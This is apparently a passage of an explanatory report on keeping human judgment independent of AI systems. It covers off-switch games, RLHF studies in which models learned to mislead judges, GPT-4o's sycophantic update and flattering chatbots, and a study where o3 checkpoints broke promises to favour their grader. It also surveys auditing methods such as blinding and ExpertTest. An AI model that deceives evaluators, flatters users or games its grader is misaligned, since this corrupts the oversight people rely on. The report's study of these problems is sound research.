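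The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code that will delete some files on a user's computer. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

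| User's system | Payoff from running old code | Payoff from running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only if she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So a system that shares the user's goals can have a good reason not to consult a perfectly rational user.

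Garber and colleagues also prove that if the person knows nothing relevant that the AI lacks, there is a best plan in which the AI never asks. This covers both an AI that has learned everything Ruth knows about her own taste and an AI whose summary of a film is her only evidence about it. In some cases, giving the person more information makes the AI defer less often. Garber and colleagues also cite *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) for its finding that even an AI with the same goals as the person can have an incentive to take actions that leave the person with a less informative view than some alternative would.

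### Training on approval

The robot in the off-switch game maximises the action's actual value to the person. Developers cannot observe that value, so they often train AI systems on what people report. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their judgments. Training then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

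Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The judges approve every right answer and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. The table shows three ways training could raise their approval.

| | Right | Wrong but approved | Wrong and rejected | Approval | Share of errors the judges catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 10 | 30 | 70% | 75% |
| Model corrects 10 errors | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 67% |
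| Model makes 10 errors convincing | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 50% |
| Model corrects every error that judges catch | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The second and third rows have the same approval, so a score based on approval does not favor better answers over more convincing mistakes. Which of them training produces depends on which is easier to learn.

In the last row, the judges are as perceptive as before and the model is much better, but they can no longer find its remaining errors. This happens without any persuasion, because training removes the errors that judges reject, which lower the score, and leaves the errors they approve. A fall in the share of errors that people catch is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned to mislead them.

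In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect on real judges. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the story questions, they used one reward model trained on judgments of similar answers and another trained on general comparisons of chatbot responses. They rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few such tests. Thirty-five people then checked the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students checked the programs, with ten minutes for each.

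| Task and source of reward | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar answers | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Stories, general comparisons | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which makes the comparison fairer. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while accuracy hardly changed. The judges put in at least as much effort as before, using their full three minutes on the stories and spending slightly longer on the programs. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers about stories. It also wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the judges' own tests despite being wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded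 actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

Later work has cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models did not see the stories at all. The trained model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and its reward did not depend on whether it did.

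Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general comparisons, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two versions, although they found that the code had also truncated about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues told them that the limit on information was deliberate, because real judges can't read long documents either.

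The two sets of results are compatible. When a model can earn approval by being right, training may well make it more accurate. Wen's setup removed that option, and the model became more convincing instead. Wen's study is therefore weak evidence about chatbots in general, but it is still relevant to questions where neither the judge nor the reward model can check the answer. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say it has already had this effect in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

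### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented commercial case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model gave responses aimed at pleasing users, which included flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. Researchers call this kind of excessive agreement *sycophancy*.

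OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

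Those users truthfully reported that they liked the model. But OpenAI's written specification for how its models should behave discourages sycophancy, and users' enjoyment was poor evidence of whether the update met that specification. The expert testers knew the specification well and could compare the update with earlier models they had used. Their doubts were vague, but they were the only warning OpenAI reports having had before release.

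OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April, after two days of monitoring early use and user feedback. User feedback, which had contributed to the problem in training, also helped to reveal it after release. Companies don't always get such a clear warning, because a model that flatters people less obviously could please them for much longer. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI also promised to change its training methods.

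### Do people reward flattery?

Experiments suggest that users' liking for the update was not unusual. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users said they had done, and found that the models did so about 50% more often than people. In 2,000 online forum disputes where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

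In one of two experiments on the effects of this, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

| | Flattering chatbot compared with the critical one |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
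| Rating of the chatbot's answers | 9% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | 8% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

In the experiment where 804 other people read about someone else's dispute, the effects were in the same directions. The version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

The comparison exaggerates how much people prefer flattery to ordinary advice. The critical chatbot had instructions to find fault with the user in every case, so some of the difference may show that people dislike unfair criticism. But users of the flattering chatbot called it objective and unbiased about as often as users of the critical one did, so they don't seem to have recognized the flattery.

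People who discuss a quarrel with a chatbot know things it doesn't, such as what the other person said and how they looked saying it. A good adviser would ask about this. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may have kept users from drawing on what they knew. If greater trust also leads people to give more weight to the chatbot's later advice, training on their ratings would gradually make the ratings less informative, though Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

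### Models that favour their grader

A model trained on approval could learn a general policy of doing whatever its grader rewards, even when it has information that its users or developers want something else. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, and in much of today's training it is a program. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this policy in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training.

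The test has to separate the grader's preferences from everyone else's, because a model that follows its developers behaves the same as one that follows its grader when the developers and grader agree. The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

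| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty thus depended far more on what the documents had taught it about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless choices of coding style, where later versions increasingly followed the grader over users or leaders. When the documents described users and leaders wanting different things, with no grader involved, the versions differed much less. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authorities in general.

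The evidence of a trend comes from a single training run, and the tests mostly used short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their method extensively before it gave reliable results. They tested whose preferences a model follows, not whether it tries to change those preferences. But if a person were the grader, a model that pursued her approval would gain nothing by protecting her ability to disagree with it.

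### What pushes the other way

A company has reasons to protect its users' judgment, and the model it trains may not share them. If users' ratings just repeat the system's predictions, the company loses the evidence it needs to improve its product. It also has a reputation to protect, and OpenAI withdrew its update within days of releasing it. Users can also leave a system that serves them badly, and even MovieLens members who didn't know the site's predictions were false became less satisfied with it.

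These pressures work best when people find out how good the advice was. Ruth will soon know whether a recommended film bored her, but someone a chatbot talked out of apologising may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to use the flattering chatbot again. The experiments measured intentions after a single session, so people might still tire of flattery. Cheng and colleagues suggest it could lose its appeal once people recognise it, just as people stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

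A short planning horizon gives a system less incentive to change people's tastes, but it does little to prevent flattery, because flattery can earn a thumbs-up in the same conversation.

Developers can also penalise a system for shifting users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues, whose simulated recommender drove all its users to the same preferences, proposed a way to do this. Their method learns from data on users' behaviour how preferences change in response to recommendations, then predicts the effect of a new recommender before its release. It compares the predicted preferences with "safe" reference points, such as the user's initial preferences and those she would develop if she saw random recommendations. During training, the recommender loses points for choices that would score badly by those reference preferences.

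The festival pass shows how strong such a penalty has to be. If the assistant changes Ruth's taste and buys the pass, the purchase is worth 10 by her new taste but still only 2 on average by her old one. Let λ be the weight that the score gives to her old taste. Changing her taste is then worth

2λ + 10(1 − λ) = 10 − 8λ

Asking her and leaving her taste alone is worth 6. Asking is therefore better if the weight λ is more than one half. If λ is smaller, the penalty reduces the gain from changing her taste but doesn't remove it.

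In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, recommenders trained with a penalty stayed much closer to the safe reference points, whether they planned ahead or considered only the next step. The method's estimates also ranked the recommenders in the same order as the simulated users' true preferences did. With real users, developers have no true preferences to compare against, so they could check only whether the method predicts what people do. The method also relies on an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their choices. If that assumption is wrong, the method could miss a real shift or penalize a harmless one.

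## How can an independent human judgment be kept, and tested for?

A penalty for changing people's tastes works only if the developer imposes it, and asking Ruth for approval helps little if the system has already influenced her answer. People who want to check a system against human judgment can instead collect that judgment before the system affects it. They can also test whether that judgment contains information the system lacks.

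### Separate judgments and a tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and her answer decides it.

The researchers simulated this procedure rather than running it live, using the ten datasets described earlier and pairing people who had judged the same case without advice. The procedure was more accurate than people with AI advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with people whose AI advice came with an explanation. It did worse in three, all about fake hotel reviews, where people on their own were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tie-breakers.

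The procedure needs a second person to break a tie in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. An organisation could keep its best people for this role. When a weak performer judged first and a strong one broke the tie, the procedure beat giving the weak performer AI advice by 17 points.

| Initial disagreement | People with AI advice | Separate tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 34% adopted the AI's answer | 71% gave the AI's answer |
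| AI wrong, first person right | 80% kept their own answer | 47% rejected the AI's answer |

The procedure did better overall because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than people with advice.

The 80% partly reflects the stubbornness described earlier. The 47% is more worrying because more than half of these tie-breakers made the AI's mistake, even though they had not seen its answer and another person had just judged the same case correctly. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, tie-breakers would have been right about as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Some cases are probably hard for both people and the AI.

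A person's judgment is *independent* if they form it without seeing the system's output and their mistakes do not tend to coincide with the system's. Having the person and the system judge separately ensures the first condition but not the second.

For checking the AI, the first person's answers are more useful than the final decisions. When the AI was wrong, people on their own were right about 5 points more often than people with advice, and 17 points more often than the full procedure. The tie-breaking rule can also cost accuracy if the AI is much better than the people. It amounts to a majority vote between the AI and two people. If the AI is right with probability q, each person with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated, the vote is right with probability

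p² + 2p(1 − p)q

If p is 70% and q is 90%, this is 87%, which is less than the AI achieves alone. A company in this position could follow the AI's answers and still collect separate human judgments on a sample of cases to find the AI's errors.

A tie-breaker can't help with Ruth's taste. The closest substitute is her own rating after she has watched the film, if the site hides its prediction until then.

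### What other arrangements protect

| Arrangement | What it protects or reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | The person's own view | Influence from earlier use |
| Auditors who don't know the AI's verdict | The auditor's judgment | Influence on the users she audits |
| Random review of cases where both sides agree | Errors that the person and the AI share | Errors that the reviewer makes too |
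| A group that never used the system | Lasting changes in taste or skill | Influence from similar systems |
| Records from before first use | The old preference | Anything nobody asked about |
| Probabilities instead of votes | Doubts too weak to change a vote | Evidence the person never gathered |

Even when people get the same information, its order matters. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people estimated a quantity after reading background information and seeing an anchor, a number that can pull estimates towards itself. Their estimates were 51% of the way from the anchor to the truth when the anchor came first, and 68% when it came after the background information. Ruth should therefore watch the trailer before she sees the site's prediction, and it is safer still if she also enters her own expectation first.

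The form should also let the person filling it in answer "I don't know". In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people declined to judge 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When people with AI advice were paid for correct answers, they still declined only 7% of the time. An auditor who asks people before they see the AI's advice, and accepts "I don't know", can see which answers have some evidence behind them.

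Medicine has the most experience with blinding, which means hiding information from the people who judge results. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) combined 47 studies of whether blinding affects trial results. The best comparison covered 83 trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without the treatment, was 14% lower when the assessors knew. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded ones would have found about 0.69.

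The effect of unblinded assessment seems to depend on how much judgment the outcome requires. According to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of such research, unblinded assessors lowered the odds ratio by about 36% for subjective outcomes, although that figure comes from a single study and is imprecise. When researchers pooled subjective and objective outcomes, they found almost no difference between blinded and unblinded assessment. An opinion about an AI's answer is a subjective outcome, so blinding should matter more for it than for a blood test.

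Blinding an auditor to the AI's verdict is easy when the verdict is a score that can be hidden from her. It is harder when she has to judge text the AI wrote, because she has to read the text to assess it, and reading it may persuade her. She can still answer the question herself from the original sources before she reads the AI's answer.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends several of these safeguards for hospitals that use one AI to grade notes written by another. Clinicians should rate the same notes without seeing the AI's grade or each other's ratings, and the hospital should keep their original ratings even after they settle their disagreements. The hospital should also give reviewers a random sample of the notes that the AI did not flag, and of those on which the AI and the clinicians agreed.

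Their reason for checking agreements is that the person and the AI may have made the same mistake. In the earlier example, Ruth votes on 1,000 films before seeing the AI's predictions, and 30 of the AI's 100 errors are among the 660 films on which they agree. An auditor who investigates only disagreements would miss those 30. If the auditor also checked 100 of the agreements at random, she would find four or five errors on average, and could estimate the error rate among all 660 to within about four percentage points.

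Abou Mrad and colleagues also warn against reusing a test. Cases that developers have never seen give independent evidence about a system only until the results guide their revisions. The same goes for human judgments. If a company keeps choosing the version of its chatbot that scores best with a panel of careful judges, it will gradually select for errors that the panel misses.

Stating a probability preserves weak evidence that a yes-or-no vote would lose. Amin and colleagues point out that two independent pieces of evidence can together justify a decision that neither justifies alone. Suppose 20% of patients with a certain symptom need an operation, and a hospital operates if the chance is above 50%. For one patient, an AI's evidence alone raises the chance to 40%, and so does a doctor's independent evidence. Both would vote against operating, but their combined evidence puts the chance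 at 64%, which the hospital can work out only if both state their probabilities.

### Unexposed groups and earlier records

None of these safeguards can show that the system has already changed what people want. As with social media feeds, detecting such a change requires comparing users with people who have never used the system, or with a record of what the users wanted before they started.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) proposes a trial with four groups. One group would have AI assistance throughout, an unexposed group would never have it, a third would start using it at staggered times, and a fourth would stop at staggered times. Researchers could then estimate four effects on any given day.

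| Effect | People with this history | Compared with people who |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always had the AI | Never had it |
| Immediate | Got it today for the first time | Never had it |
| Habituation | Always had it | Got it today for the first time |
| Skilling | Lost it today after always having it | Never had it |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. Suppose an AI makes doctors 8 points more accurate on the first day, but growing overreliance later lowers their accuracy by 6 points. A trial that measures only the global effect will show a gain of 2 points and hide the overreliance. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

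The skilling comparison can also test for changes in taste. If people who have just lost a recommender still enjoy slow dramas more than people who never had it, the recommender has probably changed their taste as well as their ratings. The comparison group should be people who have never used the system, because in the experiment on X's feed, turning the algorithm off did not reverse its effects.

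Many trials give the same person AI advice on some cases and not on others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) shows that this design can understate an algorithm's effect, because a judge's experience with the algorithm may change her decisions on cases where she doesn't see its advice.

A record of people's preferences from before they first used an AI system lets researchers measure how those preferences have changed. Researchers also need to compare them with similar people who never used it, since tastes also change with age and fashion. If Ruth's average rating of slow dramas has risen by 0.8 stars since she joined the site, and that of similar people who never joined has risen by 0.3, the best estimate of the site's effect is 0.5 stars. The record has to have been made before first use, because people remember their old opinions as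 closer to their present ones than they were.

### Measuring the weight on advice

An auditor who can't keep people's reports free of influence can at least measure how strong it is. Suppose the site adds a random amount z to the prediction it displays. In the linear model, Ruth's report becomes

R = (1 − w)S + w(A + z) + v

Because z is random, it is independent of both her own view S and the system's estimate A. If ratings tend to rise with z, the display must be the cause, and w is the size of the effect. For example, if raising the displayed prediction by one star raises ratings by 0.3 stars on average, w is 0.3. By the formula given earlier, the auditor then needs 1/0.7², or about two, reports to match one uninfluenced report.

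A site can estimate its average w by raising half of its predictions by half a star and lowering the others by the same amount. Given the variances in the model, it needs only about 2,000 ratings to get within 0.1. To measure Ruth's own w as precisely, it would need about 2,000 ratings from her alone.

Users may object to being shown false predictions, and in some settings showing them would be unethical. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues avoided false predictions in an experiment at a selective American university. They built two models that were about equally good at predicting whether the university would admit an applicant. Each model scored the 19,545 applicants from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73% of them. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw, so nobody received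 a score from a model known to be worse.

When the scores differed, they were about two points apart on average. Showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 1.1), which could be due to chance. Since the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, showing the higher score could still have raised an applicant's chances by a quarter. But there is no sign that the officers simply followed the score, which the university had introduced to help them decide which applications to read first.

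A film site could do the same with two equally accurate recommenders. The design measures how much people's judgments depend on which prediction they see. It can't detect an influence that both predictions share, such as a tendency to overrate new releases.

Researchers can also measure w by asking people for an answer before and after they see the advice, as in the forecasting experiment described earlier. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did this with pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Their average weight on the AI's advice was 0.51, and they relied on it more under time pressure. A test without time pressure may therefore underestimate the weight in a busy clinic. Asking for a first answer could also lower the measured weight, if it makes people reluctant to abandon that answer.

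### Does a person's judgment add anything?

A low w shows that people's reports mostly reflect their own views, but those views may contain nothing useful. Alur and colleagues devised a test for this, which they call ExpertTest:

1. Find pairs of cases that look identical, or nearly so, in all the data available to the algorithm.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two human judgments.
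3. Calculate how accurate the human judgments are after these swaps.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Compare the results with the accuracy of the judgments as people really made them.

If people use only the information the algorithm has, swapping their judgments between two cases with the same data should make no systematic difference to accuracy. If the real judgments are more accurate than nearly all the swapped versions, people must have used other information. Formally, the null hypothesis is that the outcome Y and the human judgment H are independent given the algorithm's data X.

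The emergency-department study used data from 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, and X was the nine facts in the standard risk score. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair mostly changed nothing, usually because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients. But 42 swaps would have made the decisions less accurate, and only two would have made them more accurate. The doctors may have learned things the score leaves out by talking to patients, such as who was taking blood thinners. Still, their decisions were right only 55% of the time, compared with 79% for the best simple cut-off on the score. They admitted 86% of patients, which was cautious but often unnecessary.

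The same test would work for Ruth. The site could pair films for which it predicts the same rating and check whether she later prefers the one she expected to like more. She would have to state her expectations before seeing the predictions, because copying them would hide whatever she knows, as in the linear model at w = 1.

Influence can also make the test credit her with knowledge she doesn't have. Suppose the site shows her an exciting trailer for one of the two films, and the trailer raises both her expectation and her later enjoyment. Her expectation then predicts her rating, but only because of the trailer. To avoid this, the auditor has to include in X everything the system showed her.

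A related problem, which Alur and colleagues leave open, is that a judgment may itself affect the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts their test to college advisers, whose job is to change what happens to students. The adapted test checks for a link between advisers' actions and students' later results that the college's records can't explain. Such a link is necessary to show that advisers used their own knowledge of a student, but it isn't proof, since good advice would also produce one.

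ExpertTest shows whether people add information but not how much. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* gives a way to measure the amount. The researcher trains one statistical model to predict the outcome from the AI's output alone, and another from the AI's output and the human judgment together. She then uses each model to choose the best decision in cases that neither model has seen. The difference in payoff between the two sets of decisions is the marginal value of the human judgment, as defined earlier. If the payoff is based on squared error, this is the information advantage, provided the human judgment captures everything the person knows. Chen and colleagues made the same kind of comparison when they added members' guesses to their film forecasts and cut the error by 26%. In an application to chest X-rays, radiologists' reports added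 value to all five AI models the researchers tried, and each model also added value to the reports.

The result depends on which decision the payoff describes. If a hospital operates only when the chance is above 50%, a doctor's evidence that moves a patient from 10% to 30% has no value for that decision, though it would have value for another. An auditor who doesn't know how people will use the information should therefore score probabilities, using a rule that rewards any improvement in them.

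### Signals that are harder to influence

Auditors can also look for signals that an AI system can't easily influence. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* notes that unblinded assessment is unlikely to bias a count of deaths. Subjective reports are easier to bias. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, patients who know which treatment they are getting exaggerate its benefits by an average of 0.56 standard deviations.

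Reports of pain can be influenced too, although it is hard to talk someone out of a toothache. When researchers compared placebos with no treatment, they found significant effects only on symptoms that patients reported themselves, above all pain. *Evidence for placebo effects on physical but not on biochemical outcome parameters* describes that work and also reports effects on some bodily measurements, but not on biochemical ones. Pain is still useful evidence, because someone in severe pain will usually go on reporting it whatever a system predicted. A mild ache, like mild boredom during a film, is easier to influence.

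People often judge advice more reliably after they have seen its results. Liang, Hu and Liu (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ordinary training on human feedback goes wrong partly because people rate an answer by what they expect to follow from it, and the answer itself can shape those expectations. They propose collecting feedback only after people have seen the consequences. If a chatbot persuades someone to buy an unsuitable laptop, they may praise the advice that day but not after using the laptop for a week.

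Waiting for real consequences takes time, so Liang and colleagues have the model simulate plausible ones and show these to the evaluators. Models trained this way did better on tests of truthfulness than models trained on ordinary feedback. Liang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that the method helps even if the AI being trained produces the simulation. Simulated outcomes can reveal that people dislike a consequence the model foresaw, but an auditor needs real outcomes to discover consequences the model didn't foresee.

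A user's decision to leave is also evidence, and the company has a reason to notice it because it costs them money. The company may try to influence the decision for the same reason. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines how apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner exploit the moment when a user says goodbye to prolong the conversation. Leaving also shows that something was wrong but not what it was, and people with no good alternative may stay with a system they dislike.

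All of these signals test the system against what people want or experience now, so none would show that the system had changed Ruth's taste.

### When everyone uses an assistant

People unexposed to AI are getting harder to find. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced developers. It randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that its estimate of the speedup was unreliable and probably too low, since the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing.

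A study of tastes would face the same difficulty. People who still choose films without a recommender probably differ from Ruth in other ways, and those differences could explain any gap the researchers find. Paying people to give up their assistants for a few months avoids some of this selection, but it doesn't make them equivalent to people who never had one.

Researchers also can't be sure that answers from supposedly unassisted people are their own. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed answers produced by language models. The true share may be higher, because there is no reliable way to detect such answers. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

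If people use different assistants, researchers can compare each assistant's users, but this detects only influences that differ between assistants. If every popular assistant leads people towards the same kind of film, their users will agree with each other and the comparison will miss that influence. Abou Mrad and colleagues make a similar point about AI graders, which can share errors even when they come from different model families.

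Records made now can still serve as a baseline for later systems, even though they already contain the influence of current ones. Researchers can partly avoid that influence by asking people about new things. Before a film's release, no system has yet told Ruth whether she will like it. If a site asks her then and shows its prediction only afterwards, her answer is free of AI influence about that film, though AI may still have influenced her views on films in general.
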